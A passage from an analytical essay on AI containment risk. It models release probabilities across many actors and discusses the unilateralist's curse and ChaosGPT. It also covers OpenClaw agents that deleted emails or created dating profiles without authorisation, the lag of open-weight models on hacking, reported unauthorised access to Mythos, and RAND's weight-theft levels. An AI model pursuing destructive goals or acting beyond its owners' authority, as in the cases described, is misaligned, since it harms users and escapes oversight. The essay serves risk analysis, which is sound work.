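If four actors each have a 1% risk of a release and a fifth has a 50% risk, the chance of at least one release is 52%. Eliminating the four careful actors' risk would lower that chance only to 50%, while cutting the fifth actor's risk to 10% would lower it to 13.5%.

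The average risk in this group is 10.8%. If all five actors had that risk, the chance of at least one release would be 43.5%, lower than the group's 52%. For any given average, the chance is higher when the actors' risks differ. A survey showing that developers are fairly careful on average would therefore make the situation look better than it is. An extra safeguard helps most at the least careful actor, who is also the least likely to install it.

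### Shared failures

Actors often fail for the same reason. In 2026, one contractor's mistake gave internet access to models from several developers. If 50 actors all used the same container, and flaws in it were the only cause of releases, the chance of at least one release would be 1% a year, compared with 39.5% if the actors failed independently. But a flaw would then release all 50 systems at once. In both cases, an average of one system would be released every two years.

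Real cases probably lie in between. If half of each actor's risk came from a shared fault and half from its own mistakes, the total for 50 actors would be about 23%. Whether sharing a supplier is an improvement depends on premise 5. If a single release is enough for catastrophe, sharing is better because fewer years would have any release. If people could cope with one released system but not with 50, sharing might be worse.

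Uncertainty about *p* has a similar effect, because any error in the estimate applies to every actor. If *p* is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%, it still averages 1%, but the chance of a release with 500 actors is either 39% or almost 100%, which averages about 70%. The 99.3% in the table therefore implies more confidence than anyone has grounds for.

### Weaker systems

The best objection to the simple model is that it counts releases instead of harm. Small actors usually have weaker systems than leading developers. Suppose there are five leaders and 495 others, each with a 1% yearly risk of release. If a leader's released system would cause grave harm half the time, and anyone else's one time in 1,000, the chance of grave harm is 3% a year. Perfect containment by the five leaders would cut it to 0.5%. On these figures, careful containment by leading developers prevents most of the danger,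 and the argument's conclusion looks wrong.

It holds only while the lag lasts. Once the other 495 have systems as capable as the leaders' old ones, the chance of grave harm rises to about 92% a year, unless defences have improved by then. All these inputs are invented, but the jump from 3% to 92% comes only from many more actors having the same capability.

### The unilateralist's curse

Even a careful, well-meaning actor could release an advanced AI that should have stayed contained. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group whose members all want what is best for everyone. Any member can take an action that affects the whole group, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. Each estimates the action's value and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. Some will overestimate the value and others will underestimate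 it, so whether the action happens depends on the person with the highest estimate.

Each actor's estimate of the action's value equals the true value, *V*, plus a random error, and *F*(*x*) is the probability that the error is below *x*. If *V* is negative, a given actor wrongly favours the action with probability *p* = 1 − *F*(−*V*). The chance that at least one of *n* actors does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, the same formula as before, but here *p* comes entirely from honest mistakes.

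For example, suppose a release is truly worth −1, and the actors' errors follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. An actor then favours release only if its error is greater than 1, which happens 16% of the time. The actors are decent judges, because each is right 84% of the time and their estimates are correct on average. But the chance that at least one of five favours release is 58%.

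| True value of release | One actor favours it | At least one of 5 | At least one of 50 | At least one of 500 |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| −1 | 16% | 58% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| −2 | 2.3% | 11% | 68% | Over 99.9% |
| −3 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 6.5% | 49% |

As the lower rows show, each actor is less likely to misjudge a worse action, but a large enough group can still be likely to contain one who does. Even when release is so bad that only about one actor in 740 would misjudge it, a group of 500 has nearly an even chance of containing such an actor.

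Bostrom and colleagues give a historical case that resembles a failure of containment. In the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and all of them kept it secret. The mechanism became public anyway, because staff at the magazine *The Progressive* worked it out for themselves and published it in the belief that nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether publication was a mistake. They are more certain that Thomas Austin made a mistake in 1859, when he released one or two dozen rabbits in Australia for hunting.

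Developers of open-weight models are in this position now. According to the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, the decision to publish a model's weights rests solely on its developer's judgment. Many people sincerely believe such releases are good. An open letter published by Microsoft (2026) argues that US leadership in AI depends on a strong, open ecosystem, and that open-weight models are essential to it. They may well be right about many models. When a release is beneficial, having many actors helps, because somebody will go ahead even if others are too cautious. The curse applies only when a release is harmful, and the actors can't be sure beforehand whether it will be.

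### Lifting the curse

One remedy is for each actor to demand a more favourable estimate before acting. An actor can reason that its decision matters only if everyone else has held back, which suggests that its own estimate is too high. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that, in a case where good and bad actions are equally likely beforehand, the bar should be 0.54 for two actors and 1 for four. If release is worth −1, raising the bar from 0 to 1 reduces the chance that at least one of four actors acts from 50% to 9%.

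Another remedy is to vote. With five actors and a release worth −1, the chance that a majority favours release is 3%, compared with a 58% chance that at least one actor releases when each decides alone. American microbiologists did something similar by consensus in 1974, when they agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA. The pause held until a conference the next year settled on guidelines.

These remedies work only if everyone adopts them. The microbiologists belonged to one profession in one country, while people who can run a capable model may not know of one another. Bostrom and colleagues also discuss a country that wants to take part in a vote but plans to go ahead whatever the result. The actor most convinced that release is good has the strongest reason to do this.

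They admit that history does not clearly support conformity. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, though most colleagues with the same access presumably thought leaking them was wrong. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* gives Harriet Tubman and the medical reformer Ignaz Semmelweis as further examples of people who did well to ignore the majority. It argues that punishment, loyalty and the difficulty of finding better ways to do things already hold people back more than enough. A commenter replies that newer technologies are more likely to have irreversible global effects.

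The commenter has the better argument when a release is irreversible, because society benefited from past mavericks while also being able to abandon their failures. The case for leaving people free to decide is much stronger for an ordinary model that does limited damage. The numbers also depend on errors being independent. Developers read the same research and hire from the same places, so 50 companies may make far fewer than 50 independent judgments. This reduces the chance that one company goes wrong alone but makes it more likely that several make the same mistake.

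### Why someone would let a system out

The curse covers people with good intentions who miscalculate. Sotala offers a wider range of reasons for releasing a system on purpose.

A company can save money and move faster by letting an AI make decisions without waiting for approval. Its competitors then have to do the same or fall behind. Sotala expects large, established companies to hold back because a malfunction could cost them so much, which gives startups an opportunity. Even large losses may not deter everyone. After a software fault cost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in 2012, other firms kept trusting trading programs with enormous sums. Armed forces face similar pressure because requiring a person to approve every action slows a weapon down.

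**Moral conviction.** Somebody might believe that confining an AI is wrong, or come to see it as a child that deserves its freedom. Others welcome AI replacing people. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, quote Richard Sutton, a leading AI scientist, as saying that "we should not resist succession" to AI. They also expect some people to grow attached to chatbots and demand rights for them. Holding such opinions is very different from releasing a dangerous system, but nobody can assume that every skilled researcher agrees with the purpose of containment.

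**Confidence in safety.** The keepers may think that a system is too weak to be dangerous, or that it shares human values. This motive has the best recent evidence. AISI let its test agents use the open internet because of this kind of confidence, though nobody there wanted to release anything.

**Desperation.** A person who is dying, or a government that is losing a war, might free a dangerous system for a small chance of rescue. Sotala, drawing on the economist James Miller, notes that this would be rational for anyone who cares mainly about their own survival. A desperate government is more worrying than a dying individual because it is more likely to have a highly capable system.

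Sotala's later version of the list, in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, adds criminal and terrorist motives. People with such motives are rare, but in 1995 the cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 13 people by releasing poison gas in the Tokyo subway, hoping to bring about the end of the world. Hendrycks and colleagues use this case to introduce the danger of malicious actors, but say recklessness can be equally dangerous.

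### ChaosGPT

In April 2023, an anonymous YouTuber gave an AI agent goals that included destroying humanity, dominating the world and becoming immortal. The agent, ChaosGPT, was a modified version of Auto-GPT, a program that lets a language model choose its own next step, search the web, save files and run code. According to The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI*, ChaosGPT used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 through the company's ordinary paid service.

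The user ran ChaosGPT in "continuous mode", without approving each step. The Quint reports that the user was first warned that the agent might "carry out actions you would not usually authorize". ChaosGPT searched Google for the most destructive weapon ever built, found a Soviet hydrogen bomb from 1961, concluded that it needed more power, and posted on Twitter to win followers. Hendrycks and colleagues say it failed because it could not make long-term plans, hack computers, or survive and spread.

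ChaosGPT is evidence about people's motives for releasing an AI system. It is not evidence that a released system can do grave harm, and OpenAI could have ended it by closing an account. The YouTuber had no apparent hope of profit, no rival to beat and no emergency. Inquirer Technology's *ChaosGPT Says It Wants To “Destroy Humanity”* (2023) traces the project to the question "Can ChatGPT destroy humanity?", which suggests curiosity or a wish for an audience. The nearest item on Sotala's list is confidence that the system was too weak to matter. That confidence was correct in 2023, but it would be much more dangerous in someone who judged a stronger model by the old one.

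### OpenClaw

ChaosGPT was one person's stunt, but OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, shows how large numbers of ordinary people behave when they can decide how to run an agent. The Austrian software engineer Peter Steinberger built the prototype in an hour, according to TechTarget's *OpenClaw and Moltbook explained*, and published it in November 2025. Users send it instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp, and it reads files, controls a browser and runs commands on their computers with the same permissions as their own accounts. The model behind it usually runs on the servers of a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI, but users can choose one that runs on their own machine.

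OpenClaw comes with sandboxing tools, but *The trust boundary* states that "sandboxing is off by default" and that commands run on the host computer without asking the user. OpenClaw's security documentation describes this as deliberate and suited to a single trusted user. People who want stronger limits have to set them up. Fortune (2026) points out that a user can also give away more than intended, because the agent decides when to use its tools and how to combine them.

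*ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying agents, cites reports from late March 2026 of about 500,000 OpenClaw installations reachable from the internet. Attackers could have taken over more than 15,000 of them by known methods. OpenClaw was meant to accept connections only from the user's own machine, but faulty settings, cloud hosting and sometimes the user's own choice exposed it to the internet.

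*Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 73,093 Reddit posts in which people described using the AI agent OpenClaw. A language model sorted the posts by the human value at stake and the part of the agent involved. Fewer than 3% were mainly about approval steps or other points where a person could intervene. In a close reading of a small sample, the researchers found that users kept giving the agent access to more. One user was arranging to give it a phone number and a debit card "with access to capital".

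That finding comes from a few dozen posts, and people who write about a new tool on Reddit are probably more adventurous than most. The same study also contains evidence of caution. Users' concerns centered on the conditions they set before the agent started work, including what it could reach and when it had to ask. In posts about what the agent could access and who controlled that, users got what they wanted only 44% of the time.

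Sotala's reasons only partly fit OpenClaw. Its users mostly wanted to save time, which is a mild form of the profit motive, and many seem to have trusted that nothing serious would go wrong. His expectation about startups and established companies holds up well, since one engineer published the agent and Meta and other large technology companies then banned it (OECD, *OpenClaw AI Agent Faces Security Vulnerabilities and Corporate Bans*, 2026). But Sotala assumes in his list that somebody decides to let a system out, and OpenClaw users who accepted the standard settings never had to make that decision.

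This also makes OpenClaw a case of correlated risk, since the same default applied to everyone who didn't change it. Improving a shared default can help just as widely. Version 2.0 stops any network installation that would expose the agent without a login, according to Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* (2026). Sandboxing remains optional.

### Whether most actors want control

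A natural objection to premise 3 is that almost everyone who runs a powerful system wants it to obey them. A company loses money if its agent disobeys, a dictator wants obedient machines, and even a thief wants tools that work. Self-interest should therefore lead nearly every actor to contain its systems without being forced to.

There is good evidence for this. Some companies banned OpenClaw, and Infosecurity Magazine's *What CISOs Should Know (And Do) About OpenClaw* reports that Chinese government agencies and state-owned companies warned staff not to install it on office devices. Jamieson O'Reilly, OpenClaw's own security adviser, told the magazine he would "by no means" give such an agent unfettered access to his business. OpenAI does run persistent agents of this kind, but with sandboxes, automatic review and monitoring.

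But premise 3 needs only some actors to be careless. If 495 of 500 actors kept perfect control and the other five each had a 50% chance of a release in a given year, the chance of at least one release that year would be 97%.

Actors who want to control their AI may also fail to do so. OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Causes Data Loss and Faces Major Security Breach* (2026) describes an agent that deleted emails uncontrollably until an emergency intervention. OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Creates Unauthorized Dating Profiles, Raising Privacy Concerns* (2026) reports that other agents set up dating profiles, sometimes without their owners' knowledge. OpenAI also wanted to control the models it was testing in July 2026, and it had far more expertise than a typical OpenClaw user.

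An agent can also obey its operator without being contained, as when a criminal has complete control of an agent and uses it to break into other people's computers. An honest company has a weaker version of the same problem, because it pays the full price of its container but bears only part of the harm from a release. Suppose a better container costs $1 million a year and removes a 1% yearly risk of a release that would cost the company $50 million and everyone else $10 billion. The company would save an expected $500,000 a year, which is less than the container costs, even though the expected saving for the world as a whole is more than $100 million a year.

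The objection is strongest when very few actors have the most capable systems. A handful of governments and large companies, each with a lot to lose, might well each reduce their risk of a release to 0.1% a year. Five such actors would have a combined risk of about 0.5% a year. Self-interest gives much less protection once hundreds of actors can run the same systems, so the objection depends on how long the group stays small.

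## How fast capability reaches other actors

How long the most capable systems stay with a handful of actors depends on whether others can run an existing model, modify it, or train a comparable one from scratch. Open-weight models let people run and modify systems they could never afford to train.

### Running, modifying and training a model

The main obstacle to running a large model is memory, because the chips have to hold all its weights at once. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, the file is about 1.56 terabytes, and one common program for running it requires at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 data-centre chips. That hardware costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, so most people who download Kimi K3 can't run it themselves.

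Instead of running an open-weight model themselves, actors can pay a cloud company to run it. Hindustan Times' *America's AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* gives the average cost of a task in one set of tests as $0.95 for Kimi K3, $0.04 for DeepSeek's best model and $2.75 for Anthropic's closed model Fable. A customer has to follow the cloud company's rules, but can choose among many companies offering the same open-weight model.

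Modifying a model means training it further, usually on far less text than its developer used. Moonshot trained an earlier model, Kimi K2.5, on roughly 30 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Training it further on 100 million tokens would take about 1/300,000 of the computation. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers altered an open-weight model so that it refused fewer harmful requests but kept most of its normal abilities.

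Training a model from scratch costs much more. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 trillion trillion arithmetic operations. If a chip does 400 trillion useful operations per second and rents for $2.50 an hour, that comes to about 4 million chip-hours, or $10 million. On the same assumptions, training xAI's closed model Grok 4 cost almost $900 million, though Epoch calls its estimate of that model's computation speculative.

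| What the actor does | Hardware | Rough cost |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Run Kimi K3 | Eight or more data-centre chips, owned or rented | About $1 per task through a cloud company |
| Modify a model of this kind | Similar or somewhat more, for hours or days | Hundreds or thousands of dollars |
| Train Kimi K2.5 from scratch | 2,000 chips for 12 weeks | $10 million |
| Train Grok 4 from scratch | 100,000 chips for five months | $900 million |

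The training costs cover only one successful run. They leave out salaries, experiments and failed attempts, which can cost more than the run itself.

### Measuring the lag

Most measurements of the lag compare open-weight models with closed ones, whose weights the developer keeps private. In these comparisons, the lag is the time since a closed model first matched today's best open-weight model.

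AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports how GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did on two kinds of test. On 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On a set of simulated networks, including one with a 32-step attack that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it had fewer networks than short tasks. AISI had previously measured a lag of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

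Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, used its general index and averaged the lag since January. Epoch has a separate index for hacking, on which Z.ai's newer model, GLM-5.3, scored 160, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. GPT-5.4 had scored 157 in March, and in April GPT-5.5 had scored 162 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview 165. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

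Sebastian Raschka, an AI research engineer, uses one fixed version of a general index so that scores stay comparable over the years. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, a summary in Japanese, explains that he starts from the release date of a model's weights and looks back for the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high.

Mozilla, which advocates open models, used METR's estimates of the longest task a model can complete half the time. Lyptus Research used 291 tasks in an earlier comparison of hacking ability, The Decoder reported.

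| Measurement | Ability | Lag |
| :- | :- | :- |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Mantell and Stewart, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Hacking | 5.7 months |
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 3 months |

### Why the figures differ

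Some of the difference is real, because open-weight models seem to be further behind at hacking than at the average task. They may be weak at other things too. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photos of furniture assembly.

The measured lag also depends on the date of the count. Raschka found that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a closed model released 64 days before it. By 3 December, the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had come out. Closed models passed GLM-5.3's hacking score in April, about four months before Z.ai released it in August. Epoch published its figure of six to seven months in October, so that figure includes about two months that passed after the release.

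Small errors in a score can also change the estimated lag a lot. On Epoch AI's general index, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, five months after Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score. But GPT-5, which was more than eight months older than Kimi K2.6, had scored only 1.6 points lower. The uncertainty in each score is larger than that, so the estimated lag could easily have been eight months instead of five.

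Test scores may overstate the abilities of open-weight models. In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thought that model probably did better on tests than in practical use and put it about six months behind. AISI's figures may slightly understate open-weight models' abilities, because AISI made no special effort to get the best out of them. With possible errors in both directions, "roughly three to seven months" is about as precise as the evidence allows.

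These figures describe how long open-weight models took to catch up with earlier closed models. Catching up with today's best closed models could take more or less time. In July, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by the British institute and its US counterpart, found that Kimi K3 was still well below the newest closed models at hacking.

### Capabilities that outsiders can't see

A developer has a capability before it releases or announces the model. Suppose a company's internal model can do something in January, the company sells access to it in April, and an open-weight model can do the same in August. Comparing release dates gives a lag of four months, but the true lag is seven. Tech Jacks Solutions makes the same point about unpublished models in its summary of Epoch's May finding.

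Some models also stay restricted after their developers announce them. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from general sale (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). Raschka's method counts only closed models that the public can use, so it would leave out such a model. Epoch's hacking index includes it, which is another reason to expect the two measures to give different results.

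Open-weight developers also wait before releasing models, but other actors can't use those models until the weights are public. The true lag is therefore longer than the measured one, and nobody outside the companies knows by how much. Outsiders also can't prepare for a capability they don't know exists.

### From data centre to home computer

In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single gaming graphics card costing less than $2,500 could run models as good as the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, a Qwen model with about 30 billion weights scored 53 on one general index in July 2025. OpenAI's o1 had scored 52 in December 2024, when it was among the leading models.

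Small models can do this partly because developers train them on a lot of data and partly because users can store each weight with less precision. At half a byte per weight, 30 billion weights take up 15 gigabytes, which fits in the card's 32 gigabytes of memory. Epoch cautions that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular tests, so the practical lag may be somewhat longer.

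Epoch's list of its work on open-weight models, which runs to the end of October 2026, has no newer measurement of this kind. The closest thing to an update is a chart in Mozilla's September report. According to Tom's Hardware, the best open-weight model that fits on one server was 10 points behind the top model, and the best that fits on a single GPU was 23 points behind. The article notes that this gap is larger than the four months reported for models running in the cloud.

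Mozilla's chart is in points and Epoch's finding is in months, so comparing them doesn't show whether home users have fallen further behind since 2025. But the leading open-weight models have outgrown home hardware. Kimi K3's file would fill the memory of about 49 of the gaming cards Epoch considered. Once such a model is published, companies, governments and anyone willing to rent servers can run it well before people can run it privately at home.

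### Cheaper training

Training a model of a given ability gets cheaper as chips improve and researchers find better algorithms. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-4, from March 2023, took an estimated 21 trillion trillion operations to train and scored 126 on the general index. Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, took less than a third as many and scored 148.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated from models published between 2012 and 2023 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, matching the performance of a training run that costs $10 million today would cost $1.25 million in two years, even if chips got no cheaper.

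Rates of algorithmic progress measured on large training runs may exaggerate how quickly training gets cheaper for developers with only a few chips. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested important innovations in small models and found that together they accounted for less than a tenfold gain in efficiency, compared with an estimated gain of about 22,000-fold over the same period. Much of the difference came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage over the older design grows with the amount of computation.

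### Training over the internet

Actors without a data centre could also pool their computers, if the chips exchanged updates less often than in ordinary training. In DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their updates. In experiments with eight groups of chips, the method matched ordinary training with 500 times less communication.

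The company Prime Intellect used a version of this method in 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on servers on three continents. In March 2026, *Covenant-72B* reported a model with 72 billion weights, trained over the internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Its developers called the training run the largest of its kind so far. Anyone with suitable hardware could join without their approval.

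Training Covenant-72B took about 0.48 trillion trillion operations, by the usual rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token. That is about eight times as many as INTELLECT-1 took, but a twelfth of Epoch's estimate for Kimi K2.5 and about a thousandth of its estimate for Grok 4.

Combining computers over the internet doesn't make computation cheaper. The contributors to INTELLECT-1 supplied servers with eight data-centre chips each, not home computers. For now, somebody who wants a capable model will do much better to download one. Training over the internet would matter more if companies stopped publishing weights, or if governments restricted large data centres.

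### Efficiency also helps the leaders

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) argues that cheaper training has two effects. The access effect is that more actors can afford to train a model of a given ability. The performance effect is that every actor can train a better model for the same money. The biggest spenders can use the savings to reach new capabilities first, so they may keep their lead even as older capabilities spread.

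Suppose one developer can spend $1 billion on a training run and another $10 million, and the first uses its whole budget to develop a new capability. If the cost of developing that capability halves every eight months, the second developer can afford it after about 53 months, when the cost has fallen a hundredfold. By then, the first developer's $1 billion pays for the equivalent of 100 times as much training as it did originally.

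The measured lag is far shorter than four and a half years because leading open-weight developers have more money than the smaller developer in this example and can learn from published research and other companies' models. They also give their weights away, so most actors will get a capability long before they could train it themselves. How fast capability spreads therefore depends heavily on decisions by a few companies close behind the leaders.

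The performance effect is a good reason to expect new dangers to appear first at the largest developers, where containment can do the most good. It is less reassuring about older dangers, because if a certain level of skill is enough to cause grave harm, a model with that skill can still cause it after someone else builds a better model, unless the better model helps people defend themselves. Pilz, Heim and Brown accept this and want governments to prepare for dangerous capabilities to become widely available.

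### The spread of one restricted capability

The ability to find software flaws and build complete attacks from them shows how quickly a restricted capability can spread. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) describe Mythos Preview as the first model that could build such sophisticated attacks by itself. They work at Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking.

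| Date | What happened | Months since the announcement |
| :- | :- | :- |
| 7 April 2026 | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and restricts it to chosen defenders | 0 |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 comes out, at about the level of closed models from February or earlier | 2 |
| August 2026 | Z.ai releases GLM-5.3 | 4 |
| October 2026 to April 2027 | A gaming card can run a comparable model, if Epoch's 2025 finding still holds | 6 to 12 |

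The last row is a projection, and the later date seems more likely given the size of recent models. The count also leaves out the time before Anthropic's announcement.

Whether GLM-5.3 caught up depends on the test. Kumari reports that in Anthropic's tests on a part of the Chrome browser, it built complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, a difference that chance could easily explain. On Epoch's index, GLM-5.3 was five points behind Mythos Preview, while the best closed models had reached 171. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* also reports that GLM-5.3 scored much lower than the newer Mythos 5 at building attacks.

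GLM-5.3 can be dangerous without matching the newest model. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) found in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that it could produce working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox, for roughly $1,000 of computing each.

### Whether a few months matter

Restricting closed models might seem pointless if open-weight models catch up within months. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". He describes a hacker of doubtful skill who used two closed models to break into at least 14 companies, and argues that a model running on the hacker's own computer could now do the same. He would rather governments improved computer security than restricted the leading models.

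Uren is probably right that routine hacking no longer requires a leading model. But when he published his article in June, two months before GLM-5.3 came out, nobody could yet download the capability that Anthropic was restricting. He conceded that open-weight models could not yet run completely automated campaigns.

The usual reply is that a few months give defenders time to act. AISI calls the lag "preparation time", and Fasano and colleagues report that organisations with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Anthropic is judging its own decision to limit access, and those flaws may not all have been fixed. Still, if Anthropic had sold the model to everyone in April, criminals could have tried to use it four months before GLM-5.3 was available.

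A restriction on one model loses most of its value once an equally capable open-weight model is out, which is a reason to reconsider old restrictions. New restrictions can still be useful because open-weight models take time to match each new capability. How much progress happens during that lag also matters. Mowshowitz writes that open-weight models are fewer months behind than they used to be, but "the months are denser now". If progress keeps speeding up, the same four-month lag will have to be enough time to prepare for larger jumps in capability.

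## Access controls on models and their weights

The argument from many actors assumes that access controls can't reach everyone who might run a dangerous system. Developers use two kinds of control, which fail in different ways. Control over use determines who may send requests to a model and which requests it will answer. It includes accounts, identity checks, customer vetting, filters, and training the model to refuse some requests. Control over possession determines who holds a copy of the weights. It depends on guards, encryption, and limiting how many people can access the files.

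### Why control over use depends on possession

A developer can control how its model is used because every request passes through its servers, where it can check the account, block the answer and keep a record. Someone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own machine, where the developer can do none of this.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) found that a thief with a model's weights would need only hardware and the model's architecture, the plan of its network, to run it. The hardware would cost an estimated less than half a cent per thousand tokens for the leading models of the time, and the thief might be able to work out the architecture from the weights. Training GPT-4 from scratch, by comparison, reportedly cost $78 million.

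Neither kind of control restrains an actor who has trained a comparable model or downloaded one.

| Who wants the capability | Can the leading developer control use? | Can it control possession? |
| :- | :- | :- |
| A customer | Yes | Yes, since the customer never receives the weights |
| An intruder using someone else's access | Only after noticing | Yes |
| A thief with a copy of the weights | No | Not any more |
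| Someone who downloaded an open-weight model | No | No |
| Someone who trained a comparable model | No | No |

### Mythos and Project Glasswing

The best-known attempt to control how a model is used is Anthropic's restriction of access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Criminals could use the same skill to break into systems, so Anthropic wanted defenders to have access first.

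Anthropic gave access to the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so they could look for flaws in their own systems. It offered them up to $100 million in usage credits.

The company didn't expect the restriction to hold for long. It wrote that such capabilities would soon spread, perhaps to people with no commitment to safety. It had no plans to sell Mythos Preview generally, but it wanted to develop filters good enough to let everyone use models of that strength.

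Anthropic later began offering one model under two names. It describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as the same model with different safeguards, according to *How to Use Claude Mythos*, a page on the personal website mythos.one. Fable, on general sale since 1 September 2026, declines high-risk requests about hacking and the life sciences or hands them to one of Anthropic's Opus models. Mythos answers more of them, but only for vetted organisations. In October, Anthropic introduced three tiers of access for security professionals, who apply for the one that suits their work.

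This arrangement gives the public most of what the model can do, which a flat refusal to sell would prevent, but it depends heavily on the filters and the vetting. It also doesn't make theft less dangerous, because a thief who took the weights behind Fable would also have the weights behind Mythos and could run them without Anthropic's filters.

### Reports of unauthorised access

The April restriction may have failed on the day it began. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that a handful of people in a private online chat had been using Mythos Preview since its announcement. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group had reportedly not used the model for attacks.

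Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access to its Mythos model through a supplier's systems, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*. It had found no sign of a breach beyond those systems. Bloomberg's report relied on an unnamed source, so the details are uncertain. If the report is right, the outsiders could use the model but did not get its weights, and Anthropic could still cut off their access.

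David Lindner, head of security at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that "it was bound to happen". He thought thousands of people probably had access across the approved companies. Small individual risks add up across customers just as they do across developers. If each of 3,000 people has a 1 in 1,000 chance of letting an outsider in during a year, the chance that at least one will is 95%. Lindner also said that China must already have gained access, but he was guessing from how easily a chat group had done so.

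### RAND's five security levels

Protecting the weights themselves is a more familiar problem, since companies and governments have long guarded secrets. RAND interviewed about 30 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from cracking passwords to bribing staff to an armed break-in. It found attackers had already used the vast majority of these methods against real targets. It then defined five security levels, each based on the kind of attacker it should stop.

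| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples | Some of what it adds |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers | Logins that need more than a password |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Individual professional hackers | Weights stored only on servers, in guarded data centres |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Disgruntled employees, industrial spies, well-funded terrorists | Software that makes it hard for staff to copy the weights they use, and two independent layers of security |
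| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Many intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, and four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | The few targets such a state wants most | A completely isolated network for weights not in production use, and eight independent layers |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. But a company could adopt nearly all of these measures and still lose its weights through one forgotten, badly protected copy. Strong defences against hackers also do little to stop a bribed employee. RAND's SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

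The experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require but disagreed about basic questions at the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep out any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They also disagreed about how many people should be allowed to access the weights. Some wanted to cut the number to a few dozen at most, and others considered that unnecessary or unworkable. The upper levels are therefore informed targets, and nobody has shown that a company meeting all the SL5 requirements would be safe from a determined state.

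### Which level developers meet

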